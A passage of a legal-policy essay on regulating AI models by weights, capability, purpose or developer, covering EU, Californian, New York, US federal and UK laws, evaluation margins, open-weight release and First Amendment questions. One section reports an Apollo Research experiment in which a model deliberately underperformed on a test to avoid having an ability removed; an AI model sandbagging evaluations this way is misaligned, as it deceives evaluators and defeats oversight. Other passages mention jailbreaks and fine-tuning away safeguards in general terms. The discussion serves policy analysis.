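A design assembled from public facts is a harder case. The *Progressive* case suggests that the law can treat such a combination as secret, but Judge Warren's reasons don't apply easily to models. He stressed that Morland had needed expertise to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions. Few people had both that expertise and the wish to publish, so stopping one article might have delayed the design's spread. A model can supply the expertise to anyone who asks, and if officials suppress one answer, the next user can get another in different words. The experiment with the disguised city of Paris suggests that filtering the training data may not help either.

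The provider of a hosted model can still refuse questions about the whole subject, and a secrecy law could require this. The provider loses that option once users download the weights. If ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool, and they suggest concentrating on later steps in building a weapon. Phillips similarly thought his student design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

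Treating model weights as information does little to restrict the skill of finding software flaws. There may be no particular fact to keep secret until the model examines a program and finds a flaw, and then the people who maintain the program need to know about the flaw to fix it. A born-secret rule for software flaws would make it a crime to warn a hospital about its own computers, unless the law exempted such warnings. A narrower law could punish someone who passes a flaw to a likely attacker, but the model could still find others.

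## Making the rule depend on what a model can do

A legislature worried about models that find software flaws can write a rule that applies to any model with that skill, whatever its weights contain. The legislature then needs a way to establish that a model has the skill. It can presume so from the amount of computation used in training, rely on a test result, leave the decision to an official, or consider the developer's purpose in making the model.

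Developers can estimate training compute in advance. A capability test measures the hazard much more directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and by then the weights can be stolen. An official can designate a model that no formula would have caught, though developers may not anticipate the decision. A rule based on purpose doesn't require anyone to measure the model's capabilities. It can help against tools built for crime, but it is nearly useless against a general-purpose model that is also highly capable of helping with crime.

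Recent laws use all four methods, sometimes in combination.

| Law | What brings a model or developer under it | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
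| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's thresholds | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Results of classified tests of hacking ability | Signed June 2026 | None, because participation is voluntary |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72 | Made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images | Passed in April 2026, not in force as of late August | Five years in prison |

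### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. That definition is hard to apply with confidence, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

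The first Apertus 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, falls below the EU threshold. A model of the same size would cross it after about 24 trillion training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's count, which is well above the EU threshold but well below the American ones.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far weaker than the leading ones. The developer has to substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. This seems a sensible way to divide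 the work, because the regulator can easily check the threshold, while the developer, who knows the model best, has to explain why crossing it doesn't indicate systemic risk in this case.

Nobody has to examine a model below 10^25, although it isn't presumed safe. The rule covers a small, dangerous model only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The number of users has little to do with ability, since a model that only summarises emails could have many users and a specialised hacking model only forty. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

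The definition and the presumption will also diverge. "The most advanced" models improve every few months, which raises the level of ability that counts as high-impact, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. More and more models will then cross the threshold while being far less capable than the most advanced ones. Their developers can rebut the presumption on that basis, but a regulator should be slow to accept the argument, because a model that could help a novice break into a hospital's network in 2025 can still do so after better models appear.

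Once a model is in the class, its developer must test it (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The last duty treats the weights as an artifact, although a capability triggers it. It also requires the developer to guard a dangerous file, which trade secret law does not.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. The developer can't rebut this classification by proving that the model is weak. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so an enormous model that only generated landscapes would probably fall outside the law.

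Capability matters at the next step, where developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased weights. The statute's description of that risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, where the model, for example, gave expert-level help with a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But each company sets its own capability thresholds. The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but has much less power over one that sets its thresholds too high and then keeps to them.

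New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger to life. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which had been the closest thing in either state to a direct capability rule.

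The 2025 version also covered a student model distilled from a frontier model if the student's computing cost exceeded $5 million. That threshold would have missed many such models. The 8-billion-parameter student that entry 4E091 would not cover takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations to train. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the training run costs about $100,000.

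Congress may override some of this. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws.

### A federal threshold that nobody outside can read

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), requires agencies to maintain a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and to use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to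 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners, according to the same article.

On paper, this rule comes closest of the group to depending only on what a model can do. Coverage doesn't depend on training compute, so a small model that was good at hacking could be covered. A model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology, such as designing viruses, would not be covered.

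Keeping the tasks secret has some justification, because developers could train on public tasks and some of the tasks might help attackers. But the government has withheld much more than the tasks. It finalised the voluntary framework in August and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Without knowing the threshold, developers can't plan for it and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. The government could publish the kinds of task and the score that counts while keeping the tasks themselves secret, much as examiners publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

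The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that it has become a licensing system anyway. Ten days after the order, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only once officials had agreed. Conner infers that the action against Anthropic frightened OpenAI into complying. OpenAI hasn't said so, but it had just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight and would have had good reason to agree to a delay.

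The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Those safeguards would be valuable whichever trigger Congress chose, and most valuable if it chose a secret test.

### A tool made for one purpose

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The offence doesn't require any measurement of what the thing can do. The maximum sentence is five years.

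The offence combines the artifact and capability approaches, because it prohibits possessing or supplying a thing and defines that thing by its use. Parliament also dealt in advance with the argument in the *Getty* case about whether weights are an article, by defining "thing" to include "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A weights file is at least information in electronic form, and a website that runs the model for paying customers is a service, so an offender can't avoid the offence by keeping the file on a server.

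Such a tool differs from an ordinary image generator in its purpose. A general model might be able to produce abuse images if someone defeated its safeguards, but its developer didn't make it for that. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce this material and won't criminalise AI developers. It describes people who train off-the-shelf models on large collections of abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The training data, file name and advertisement for such a model would all be evidence of its purpose, so a prosecutor wouldn't need a benchmark.

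The test is what someone made or adapted the thing for, not what its possessor plans to do with it. Someone who downloads an ordinary model intending to misuse it has not yet committed this offence. They commit it when they adapt the model, and any abuse images they create are illegal under older law. The offence does not depend on how much computation they use, so it covers fine-tuning on a home computer, which falls below every compute threshold.

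The cases in between are harder. Suppose someone strips the safeguards from a model, sells it as a tool for adult pornography, and knows that many buyers use it to create images of children. The Act doesn't define "for use", so a court would have to decide whether the seller's knowledge amounts to a purpose. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 addresses the equivalent problem for hacking tools by also punishing anyone who supplies an article, including electronic data, believing it is likely to be used for an offence. A drafter could add a similar provision here.

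Several defences narrow the offence. People who were sent the thing without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time have a defence to possession. Possessors and suppliers also have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, and the official functions of the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. Hosting companies are not liable for a file a user uploads if they don't know what it is and remove it promptly once they do. Managers are liable along with their company if they consented to its offence.

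Testing whether a model can create abuse images may mean creating some. The factsheet mentions a separate power in the Act that will let ministers permit chosen organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. A law that bans a capability should include a similar provision from the start, or the people best placed to detect the hazard will be breaking the law.

The same Act extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guides on creating abuse images. That offence follows the information framing, since it depends on whether an item contains advice. Scotland's version, in Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, defines an item as anything in which information of any description is recorded. A prosecutor could conceivably argue that this includes the weights of a model that can reproduce a guide. The court would then have to consider what a model contains, as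 the Munich court did, whereas the image-generator offence does not depend on that question.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but its commencement section leaves most start dates to ministers. In late August, the official text still marked section 72 and the parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland as prospective, meaning not yet in force. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the related offences for "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images, but that guidance doesn't bring section 72 into force.

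A rule based on purpose works well here because nobody has a legitimate commercial use for the tool. It doesn't work for models that find software flaws, because a company may train one to sell to hospitals, and the weights would be just as useful to someone attacking a hospital. For that hazard, the drafter has to go back to a rule based on what the model can do.

### Ability alone, or added risk

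An absolute trigger applies when a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through a break-in. An added-risk trigger applies only if the model makes this easier than it already was. Much of the argument over the Anthropic order was about this difference, because weaker models had found the same flaws as Fable.

The argument for counting only added risk is that restricting a model that gives attackers nothing new burdens its honest users and protects nobody. SB 53 adopts a limited form of this idea by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model provides that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model.

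Without the last few words of that exclusion, small increases in risk could add up to a large one over successive releases. Suppose novices succeed in 5 percent of attempted break-ins without AI, and a rule forbids releasing any model that raises the rate by more than 5 percentage points over what is already available. Developers then release four models, which raise the rate to 9, 13, 17 and 21 percent in turn. Each adds only 4 points, so none breaks the rule, but the success rate has more than quadrupled. An absolute limit of 15 percent would have stopped the third model. California's wording leaves earlier models out of the baseline, so a new model's answers aren't excused because an earlier model gave similar ones.

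OpenAI reached a similar solution in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological threats, it compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline stops it from slowly rising, but it will come to look artificial. By 2030 a developer could be restricting help that people have been getting elsewhere for years.

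A drafter could compromise by counting only alternatives that can't be withdrawn. A textbook, or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, will remain available whatever the regulator does. A rival's hosted model may not, since the regulator could restrict it too. If five companies each cite the other four's models as alternatives, the regulator should consider what would happen if it restricted all five.

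Added risk is also harder to measure than absolute risk, because it requires comparing a model with everything else, ideally in an uplift trial, instead of testing that model alone. For a rule that has to work on launch day, it may be best to use the absolute test as the trigger and let the developer argue, as under the AI Act, that its model adds no risk. The developer would then pay for the comparison, since it is the one that benefits.

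### What tests miss, and how a rule can allow for it

A model can score low because its testers didn't try hard enough. A law based on the score would therefore give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since weaker testing makes a model more likely to stay below the threshold. To prevent this, the rule should specify the testing effort as well as the score. It could require testers to fine-tune the model, give it the tools an attacker would have and spend at least a stated amount, and it could have someone other than the developer do the testing.

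Even a thorough test gives an uncertain result. Suppose the legislature wants to cover models that can solve more than 20 percent of a certain kind of hacking task, and the test consists of 100 such tasks. A model that would solve 25 percent in the long run will score 20 or lower about 15 percent of the time by chance. If the rule instead covers any model that scores 15 or more, it will miss that model less than 1 percent of the time. But it will also cover a model with a true rate of 18 percent, which the legislature meant to leave out, roughly four times in five. A safety margin always makes this kind of error more likely, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the law requires for the models it covers. A wide margin is justified if the law requires further tests, but a ban on release needs stronger evidence.

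Companies have used such margins themselves. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. It added a buffer so tests would give warning before a model reached the dangerous level. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to a margin that covers both abilities the tests missed and abilities that appear later.

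A margin for chance errors won't help if a model performs worse during testing. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and told them in an accompanying document that developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The experiment shows that a model can lower its score to stay below a legal threshold if it is told what the threshold is. It doesn't show how often this happens in real evaluations, because the researchers put the threshold where the model would read it and arithmetic is harmless.

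Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The regulators responded partly by testing cars on ordinary roads. Model testers can likewise make tasks resemble real use, keep the threshold out of anything the model might read, and compare test results with records of what the model does for customers. They can also fine-tune the model on correct answers, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, though nobody has shown that it always works.

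Other abilities appear after the test. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed improvements such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark performance about as much as training with five times the compute would have, and some about as much as training with twenty times the compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform on some tasks as if it had been trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, even though its official compute count would hardly change.

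The rule could require retesting at fixed intervals and whenever the developer adds a major tool. Under the EU code, developers generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Retesting works for a hosted model because the provider can act on a bad result. If the weights are public, the developer can only issue a warning, so the model needs a wider safety margin before release.

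If someone other than the developer made the change, the law needs to place a duty on that person. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus 70B, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, takes about 1.3 × 10^20, roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold, so whoever did it would not count as a provider under that test. California's law has the same gap, because it counts a person as a frontier developer only if that person's own compute use meets the threshold.

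There are good reasons to protect the many small companies that fine-tune models for customer service, but the modifications that matter most for safety are often the cheapest. A better rule would depend on what the modifier did. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards, or trained it on material about the listed hazard, would have to run new tests before passing it on. The word "adapt" in Section 72 already has a similar effect. Modifiers acting in bad faith will ignore a duty to test, and only a criminal offence is likely to deter them.

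Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. GPQA is a set of science questions written by specialists to be hard even for people with a search engine. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 percent and experts in the relevant fields scored 65 percent. In September 2024, OpenAI reported about 77 percent for its o1 model on the hardest part. A statute that named a test like that would soon be out of date, because once every new model passes, the test can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

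A statute should therefore describe the harmful ability in words and let an agency choose and replace the tests for it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds and add benchmarks by delegated act, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law each year from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European arrangement is quicker, but it gives unelected officials more control over who is regulated. That is tolerable as long as they publish their reasons and a court can review their decisions.

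### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this difficulty by basing the trigger on the company, for instance on its yearly research spending. A company that met the trigger would have to manage the risks of everything it builds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, because developers now also improve models by letting them reason for longer and by distilling large ones into small ones. A capability trigger would require every developer, including a university laboratory, to test its models just to learn whether the law applies. A spending trigger is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it spares small firms. They also think that many of the risks come from the company more than from any one model. Poor security exposes all of a company's weights at once, along with its training methods. Staff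 may use an unreleased model for months on work that nobody outside knows about. A law that applies only once a particular model crosses a capability threshold can easily miss these risks.

Much of the argument is persuasive, and SB 53 already follows it in part by reserving its fuller duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But spending is a better measure than revenue. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had nothing on sale but had raised about $3 billion, so it could afford a very large training run despite its tiny revenue.

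The problem with Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that weights and abilities don't stay with the company that paid for them. If a thief copies the 140 GB file, or a start-up distils the model for $100,000, the hazard passes to someone who spends far less than any sensible threshold. Even without a theft, Lukosiute could weaken the safeguard on Evo 2, a biology model, on a tiny budget. A threshold low enough to include people like her would cover nearly everyone who works with AI, and would give up the main attraction of regulating by company.

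Ball and Ramakrishnan can fairly reply that large developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, and that rules for them give everyone else time to prepare. How much time depends on how quickly others catch up, which a legislature can't know when it drafts the law. The legislature could make the company the trigger for duties that only an organisation can perform, such as securing its servers, reporting incidents and supervising its staff's use of unreleased models. But anyone with the file can adapt a model to attack hospitals or supply the result. For acts like these, the trigger would have to be the model's ability or the purpose of the change, and it would have to apply to a person with one rented chip as much as to Google.

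## Deciding whether publication of weights may be restricted

Suppose testers find that the 70-billion-parameter model, after a little fine-tuning, can guide a novice through a break-in at a hospital. Its developer had planned to publish the weights next month. A legislature that wants to stop the release has to decide whether a ban would do more good than harm, and then whether the constitution allows one. The answers can differ, since a ban could pass either test and fail the other.

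### What people gain from open weights

Open weights let researchers do things that providers of hosted models rarely allow. To measure how much Llama 3.1 had memorised of *Harry Potter*, researchers needed the exact probability the model gave each token. Black and colleagues had to fine-tune Evo 2 to show how weak its safeguard was. An attacker could have done the same without publishing the result.

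Open weights also make AI cheaper. Gupta, Fuller and Speer explain in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance also cited lower costs when it made this request in December 2026.

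A company with its own copy of the weights also depends less on its supplier. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers such as Legion LegalTech lost access to it overnight. A business running downloaded weights on its own servers would still have had a working model, whatever the developer or the Commerce Department decided.

The best-known statement of the case for openness is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The 25 organisations that signed it at first include Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Besides access, competition and control, the signers stress defence. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so people who protect networks need models of similar ability to find flaws and simulate attacks. They add that thieves can steal closed models too, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't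 detect. Many signers have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run open models.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The signers make a large concession when they accept that the developer loses control of the weights once they are out, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic was able to put a new classifier in front of Fable for every user. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using their copies without the classifier and also removed the model's own tendency to refuse.

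Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that openness helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he gives the example of biology, where he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The Covid vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, still arrived about eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome, and distributing them took much longer.

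In computer security the balance is closer, because attackers and the companies that fix flaws can use the same model to find them. Much depends on who gets the model first. Suppose a software company needs 60 days to write a patch and hospitals need another 90 to install it. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers have up to 150 days to exploit the flaw. If the software company gets hosted access 150 days before anyone can download the weights, attackers may have no time to exploit it. This is a reason to delay publication, but not to ban it permanently.

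### How far open models trail closed ones

A government can delay the release of a dangerous ability only until someone outside its control publishes a model with the same ability. In 2026 that publisher was usually a Chinese company. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. That puts Kimi K3 roughly four to six months behind the leading models. Amodei likewise thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

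These estimates compare general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be larger or smaller. They also exclude closed models that companies haven't released. Still, they suggest that a US ban on American companies publishing models at the early-2026 level would have kept that level of ability from the public for about half a year. That delay would have been useful to hospitals that need 150 days to patch their systems. After July, the same ban would mainly have stopped American companies from competing with K3.

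A ban on using foreign open models is a different measure, and the case for it is much weaker. Some American officials were reportedly considering one in July. Amodei objects that it would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

### Measuring the added risk of publication

The previous test of added risk compared a new model with everything already available. For a decision about publication, it is more useful to compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model as a hosted service. Suppose that out of 1,000 novices who try to break into a test network, 50 succeed with a search engine, 80 with the hosted model, and 200 with the weights after removing the safeguards. Publication then adds 120 successes over hosting. The 30 that the hosted model adds over a search engine are a reason to regulate the model, but not to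 object to open weights. If people can already download another model that gives 195 successes, publication adds only five.

In early 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea, which they called marginal risk, into a procedure. Under it, anyone who claims that open models create a risk should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, and consider how easily defenders could respond. They found that many earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. The procedure is a good check on alarming claims, but a regulator shouldn't demand complete evidence, because the best evidence of harm comes from actual attacks, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights.

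The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, adopted the marginal-risk approach in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to leave them unrestricted for now, collect evidence, decide which signs would justify action, and be ready to act if those signs appeared.

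The NTIA report's conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, and its advice to watch for warning signs is still sound. But officials withdrew Fable in June 2026 because it might help hackers, and K3 followed five weeks later. Anyone who cites the report today as a finding that open weights are safe is misusing it.

### Positions since July 2026

Few of the main participants now favour a ban on open models as a class. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated one, and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from universities and start-ups. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse.

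The letter's signers warn against "premature restrictions", while Amodei would base the decision to restrict a model on its test results. For a very capable model, a test can amount to a ban. Testers should be allowed to fine-tune a model that anyone will be able to download. Fine-tuning can usually remove the model's refusals, so a model with a dangerous ability will then fail the test however carefully its developer trained it. Amodei hopes that new methods, such as modular training, will make open models safer. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) complains that Anthropic would in effect ban everything that makes open models good. That seems exaggerated for the many models with no dangerous abilities, though less so for the most advanced ones.

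Commercial interest is a worry on this side too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics think scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google then signed the July letter within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't. A legislature can reduce the danger of capture by having someone other than a competitor run the tests.

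For the Manhattan Institute, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose giving the leading laboratories the antitrust safe harbour they want, a legal assurance that they may cooperate against security threats and distillation without being sued for collusion. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers now favour Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular, and the schedule would let them plan. The evaluation is the important condition. If the schedule pressured evaluators to pass a model by a certain date, the public would bear the risk permanently, so the agreement should let a laboratory substitute a weaker model when its intended one fails.

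### Exemptions for open models

The EU AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider needn't do either if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that allows only research, or that excludes companies with many users, doesn't qualify.

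The exemption ends once a model presents systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model has the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as one that keeps it on a server. This makes sense because publishing the weights serves much of the purpose of documentation but doesn't make a dangerous ability safer.

The American voluntary framework takes nearly the opposite approach. Sources told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and expressly doesn't restrict open models after their release. Once a model is out, there is little left to review. But exempting open models before release means that a company offering a hacking model as a hosted service, which is the safer form of release, may face a 30-day government review, while a company that plans to publish the same model faces none.

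Officials seem to have noticed the problem. On the day they previewed the framework to industry, they said they were considering extending it to open models, according to an August report in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have gone further with a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. If that power extended to open-weight models, it would probably be challenged in court.

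### The encryption and DVD cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If a law has another purpose and limits speech only incidentally, courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict expression much more than necessary. Neither test applies to a law that regulates something other than expression.

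Three cases about computer code are the closest precedents for weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had developed. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his paper about it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein on the source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, but the judges held that source code was still protected even though it could run on a computer. They expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected too.

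Rozenshtein recounts that the full appeals court then withdrew that decision and agreed to rehear the case, but the government settled before the court could rule. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding on any court, though judges and campaigners still cite it. Export law's exclusion for published material, which Harvard Law Review connects to First Amendment values, now prevents most such disputes.

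In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows why that second step matters. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock a disc rather than at anything it expressed. A court could likewise accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing them, if the restriction is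 aimed at what the weights can do.

In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and encouraged them to follow its instructions without thinking. The judges held that instructions followed this mechanically resembled commands to a machine, even though they were words read by a person. Nobody reads weights before a computer acts on them, so the case for treating them as commands to a machine is stronger.

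### Are weights speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether the government may restrict publication of weights. Rozenshtein argues that distributing weights is generally not speech, because people use weights to make machines perform calculations and not to tell each other anything. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain how a new padlock works may be to hand someone the padlock, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object, since every object conveys information about itself.

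Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from scientific data, which people also can't interpret by eye. He argues that scientists use the output of a seismograph to describe the world, whereas people mainly use weights to run a model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion and calls the sharing of weights conduct. Rozenshtein does allow exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, for example, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny.

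Paradis argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that this misdescribes the technology. The instructions are in the program that runs the model, and the weights are the data that program works on. In a language model, that data represents a huge body of human writing, which people chose and arranged to make the model describe the world in a certain way. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of other people's posts as protected expression, even when they used algorithms. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training data differently. His argument covers only models trained on language, and he assumes that a protein model gets whatever protection scientific data gets.

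He also rejects the idea that speech has to be readable. Nobody can read the pits in a CD, and a digital photograph is a string of numbers until a program decodes it. Instrumental music has no literal meaning, but the law protects it. If a developer trained one model on Fox News transcripts and another on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC, their answers would differ sharply, so weights can carry a point of view.

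Paradis is right that unreadability alone can't settle the matter, and Rozenshtein's argument is stronger when it relies on how people use weights. But the comparisons with a CD and an anthology are weaker than they look. A CD plays back a recording that somebody made for listeners, while a model can produce answers that neither its developer nor its user has thought of. An anthology reproduces the texts its editor selected, but by the capacity estimates, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold well under 1 percent of its training text. The developer's editorial choices are easier to see in the dataset, which the developer could still publish under a rule on weights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *NetChoice*, also doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI model judge what is hateful.

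The government has weakened its position slightly by listing weights for export control as "technology", a category of information. A publisher's lawyer would cite that listing, but an agency's export classification doesn't decide what the Constitution protects.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) makes a separate argument based on users' rights, that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including a chatbot. If that is correct, a law that cut people off from AI answers would need a strong justification even if the weights expressed nothing. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument and draws a comparison with video games, which the government can't ban even though their compiled code isn't speech. But most people use models through a hosted service, so they could still ask questions and read the answers if publishing weights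 were banned. The argument would be stronger if every hosted service refused to discuss some lawful subject that an open model would discuss.

A court seems more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, or none, to a rule about dangerous abilities than to protect a language model's weights as fully as it would a newspaper. But the question is unsettled, and a drafter shouldn't write a statute that depends on this prediction.

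### Rules that require permission in advance

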